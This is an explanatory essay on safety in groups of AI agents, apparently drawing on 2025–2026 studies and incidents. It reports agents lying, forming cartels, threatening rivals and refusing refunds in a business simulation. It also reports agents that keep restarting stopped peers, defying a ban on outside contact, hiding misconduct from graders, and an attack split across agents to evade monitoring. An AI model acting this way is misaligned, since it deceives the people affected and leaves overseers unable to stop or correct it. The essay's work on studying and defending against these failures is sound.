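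So agents that warn each other are safer only if they can check a warning and act on it consistently. Agents in both studies shared warnings and also spread harmful material, so the results are compatible. The eight towns provide better evidence about what happens after a warning, because the researchers kept watching for days. But Emergence AI designed its simulation to expose weaknesses and ran only one town per model, so differences between the models could easily be due to chance.

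Comparing towns where agents can send warnings with otherwise identical towns where they can't would show how much the warnings help. The researchers would need to include false warnings in both, or a town that believed every warning would look safest.

### The training dilemma

Training agents to be helpful to colleagues and training them to be hard to exploit can work against each other. William Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes this conflict with examples from two companies.

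OpenAI believes that subagent training, in which a model learns to work under another agent's direction, was an important reason its agents deferred to each other during the Hugging Face attack. An agent that learns to accept tasks from a coordinator may also accept them from an unfamiliar agent that behaves like one. Anderson adds that agents with limited room for messages have a reason to communicate tersely, which could make them harder for people to monitor.

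Anthropic ran into the opposite problem after training Claude on business tasks and training it to resist hostile agents. In Vending-Bench Arena, the contest between simulated vending businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic left out both kinds of training for Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

This is fairly good evidence that the training contributed to the behaviour, but Anthropic removed both kinds together, so it doesn't show which one was responsible. The improvement also didn't last, since the later Opus 5 proposed price floors and broke truces.

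Each kind of training could teach an agent a crude rule. Suppose the agent gains 1 point for granting an honest request, loses 4 for granting a dishonest one, and gets nothing for refusing.

| Share of honest requests in training | Always grant | Always refuse | Check, then grant only honest requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 50% | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If every request in training is honest, checking requests doesn't increase the agent's reward, so it has no reason to learn to check. If half are dishonest and the agent can't check them, it learns to refuse everyone. It learns to tell honest requests from dishonest ones only if training includes both kinds and some evidence that distinguishes them. In practice, that evidence also has to resemble what the agent will find after release.

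Research on games shows that an agent can, in principle, cooperate without being exploited. Chen and Fu's unbending strategies cooperate with cooperators and resist extortion. But a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma learns the other player's move after every round, while an agent that shares a file may never learn whether the request was honest.

Anderson also considers training that rewards each agent for its contribution to a joint task. This could lead agents to exaggerate their contributions or hide their work so that others can't take credit for it. Adding another AI to grade their conduct wouldn't necessarily help, because the agents have a reason to hide bad behaviour from the grader as long as it earns a high reward.

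Developers could investigate this dilemma by training copies of one model with subagent work only, hostile opponents only, both, or neither. They could then give every copy the same two tests: an assignment from an unauthorised agent and a chance to cheat an honest trading partner. If the copy trained on both refused the assignment and dealt fairly with the partner, the dilemma would be less serious than Anderson fears.

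### Corrigible agents in an incorrigible group

Some failures appear only in groups of agents. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that even if each agent in a group is corrigible, meaning it accepts shutdown and correction, the group as a whole may not be.

In an invented example, ten agents run a company's website. Each stops when a person tells it to and would accept a change to its instructions. To keep the site online, each agent also checks the others once a minute and restarts any that have stopped, which is a common precaution in computing.

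If a tester switches off one agent on its own, it stays off. But suppose an operator later wants to stop all ten, which takes 100 seconds at 10 seconds each. The last agent is still running more than a minute after the first one stops, so it checks the first agent and restarts it. If the operator goes round the group again, the same thing happens. No agent has disobeyed an order or tried to avoid shutdown, yet the operator can't stop the group by giving orders to its members.

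The remedy is a command that applies to the whole group and suspends the restart rule, ideally through software that the agents can't alter. The same problem can arise with goals. If a person corrects one agent's plan but the old plan remains in the group's shared notes, the agent may read it there and adopt it again. Correcting the agents one by one would then fail even if each accepted the correction.

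According to Inc. Russia, the agents in Emergence AI's Claude town also decided, without being told to, that they needed to contact people outside the simulation, and four real people replied. The agents kept this goal through four rounds of restrictions, including a ban on outside contact in the system prompt. When the researchers then cut off the means of contact, the agents took a collective "vow of silence" and sent about 81% fewer messages to each other.

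Any agent that kept seeking contact after reading the ban was disobeying individually, so this isn't a clear example of collective incorrigibility. The researchers could distinguish individual from collective incorrigibility by giving the same goal and ban to a single agent. If it stopped seeking contact when alone but continued in a group, the group would be the cause.

### Identity and reputation

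Verifying senders' identities would have stopped some of these attacks. In the eight towns, one malicious message was presented as coming from a resident, and the forged memo as coming from the administrator. Software that checked senders could have exposed both. Shapira and colleagues also found that people could impersonate others to the agents. They report that in February 2026 the US standards agency NIST made agent identity and authorisation priorities for new standards.

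But a verified sender can still be wrong or have no authority to give the order. In the chemistry laboratory, the malicious request fooled genuine colleagues, who then passed it on, so an identity check would have let their messages through. In one of Shapira and colleagues' cases, a researcher who wasn't an agent's owner asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it reset its email program and lost access to its mail. The agent needed a rule about what she was allowed to order, as well as knowledge of who she was.

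Reputation could help an agent judge a sender it has correctly identified. Anthropic notes that courts, colleagues and reputations discourage people from lying, while agents enter a market with no reputation to lose. But a record of past behaviour doesn't produce cooperation by itself. All the donors in Vallinder and Hughes's Donor Game could see such a record, yet only the Claude agents grew richer.

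Reputation also depends on identity. Suppose an agent can gain 50 by cheating a partner, and a good name is worth 5 in every later deal. If there is a 95% chance that another deal follows each one, the good name is worth

0.95 × 5/(1 − 0.95) = 95

and cheating doesn't pay. But if the agent can spend 10 on a new account that partners trust just as much, cheating gains it 40. Partners can reduce this problem by trusting new accounts less, but that makes trade harder for honest newcomers.

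It is also unclear whether a reputation should belong to each copy of an agent or to the agent's owner, since developers can copy an agent or give it a new job. A copy's good record is weak evidence of what it will do under new instructions. An owner whose reputation is at stake has a reason to supervise every copy. Attaching the reputation to the owner seems better for most commercial uses, because a company can pay compensation and an agent usually can't.

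Remembering past conduct can also help agents collude. Sellers keep prices high partly by remembering who undercut them, so a reputation for never cutting prices would be valuable inside a cartel. An attacker can also damage an honest agent's reputation with false accusations, as Microsoft Research's attackers did.

### Checking claims instead of senders

Another approach is to examine what agents say, regardless of which agent says it. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, using groups of agents that discuss a question and then vote on the answer. Some malicious agents argued for a wrong answer. In the cooperative version of the attack, the malicious agents read each other's arguments, backed the strong ones and replaced the weak ones.

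The attackers were more effective when they cooperated. The groups' average success rate was 35.7% against attackers working independently and 30.3% against cooperating ones. The paper's summary gives this as a relative drop of 5.34%, but that figure is the drop in percentage points, and the relative drop is about 15%.

The defence, called STAR, has a language model check every sentence an agent writes. STAR corrects false statements before the next round and excludes the most suspicious agents from the final vote. Across both kinds of attack, three models and three sets of questions, it raised the average success rate from about 33% to 70%. An older defence that isolates suspicious agents did better in a few cases. With GPT-5 Nano on logic questions, for example, it reached 52% against cooperating attackers, compared with 41% for STAR.

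STAR suits questions whose answers the checking model already knows or can work out. It would be less reliable in Anthropic's second trust test, where only one member knows the decisive fact. If the checker marked that fact as false because it couldn't confirm it, the group would lose the vote of the agent it most needed to hear. To verify private facts, the checker would need access to records or a way to ask for proof.

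### Mixing different models

Emergence AI's first study, released in May 2026, suggests that a team of different models isn't necessarily safer than a team of copies of one model, even though copies tend to make the same mistakes. The study put ten agents in each of five virtual worlds, four of which used a single model each and one of which used a mixture.

| World | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No crimes, and all ten agents survived |
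| GPT-5-mini | Two crimes, but all the agents died within a week |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 crimes, and all the agents died in about four days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 crimes in 15 days |
| Mixed | Claude agents took part in theft and coercion |

*Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI* (Donmez, 2026) reports the company's conclusion that safety depends on the group of agents as well as the individual model. The researchers call the change in the Claude agents "normative drift", according to Euronews (2026). A developer that tested Claude agents only with each other would have missed this change.

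The Claude agents may have copied bad behaviour from the others, but they may also have been defending themselves or competing for resources they needed to survive. Chance could also explain part of the difference, because there was only one world of each kind. Putting Claude agents among scripted neighbours that stole from each other but never from the Claude agents would help separate imitation from self-defence.

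Fortune (2026) reports that the mixed world also had the most disagreement and substantive debate. That could help a group avoid the false consensus that misled most groups in Anthropic's second trust test, although more debate doesn't guarantee better decisions. In the later study of eight towns, the mixed town didn't resist all three kinds of attack.

It may be more useful to have one model do the work and a different one check it. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family, because something in a shared environment could mislead every copy of a model at once. He says monitors are usually different models already but seldom come from different families. The two models don't have to work together every day, so the monitor has less opportunity to pick up the worker's habits. Developers would still need to test whether the two models fail on different cases, since models from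 different companies can share training data and weaknesses.

### Testing the whole group

All these remedies need tests of agents working together, which are still uncommon. According to Anderson, the only multi-agent tests in the safety reports that developers publish with new models are Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Opus 5.

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a broader set of tests, with 300 attacks on teams of four agents in education, law, finance, healthcare and news, and 100 harmless tasks. Some attacks, such as prompt injection, also work on single agents, while others make sense only in a group, such as two agents that collude or deliberately contradict each other. The researchers tested ten models under three ways of organising a team and found the teams highly vulnerable. They also propose a score that combines safety with success at the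 task. This matters because the safety instructions in the chemistry laboratory would have looked excellent if scored on safety alone.

Monitoring also has to cover agents as a group. In 2025, a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had Claude divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking pieces, then gave the pieces to separate Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect that they were parts of an attack. Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues showing that watching each agent separately fails against this method. A monitor that could connect the agents' work would have a better chance of catching such an attack, but it would need access to much more private data.

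Group tests should also run long enough for stored instructions to resurface. A one-day test of Emergence AI's towns would have missed the agent that returned to the malicious link after 46 hours. The company's researchers recommend longer tests and better separation of agents' memories and tools. Longer tests cost more, but testers could save money by advancing a simulated clock and restarting the agents with their memory files intact.

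Finally, testers have to measure what happens to people outside the group. A cartel whose members keep their agreements and punish cheats would pass a test that measured only cooperation and resistance to exploitation.
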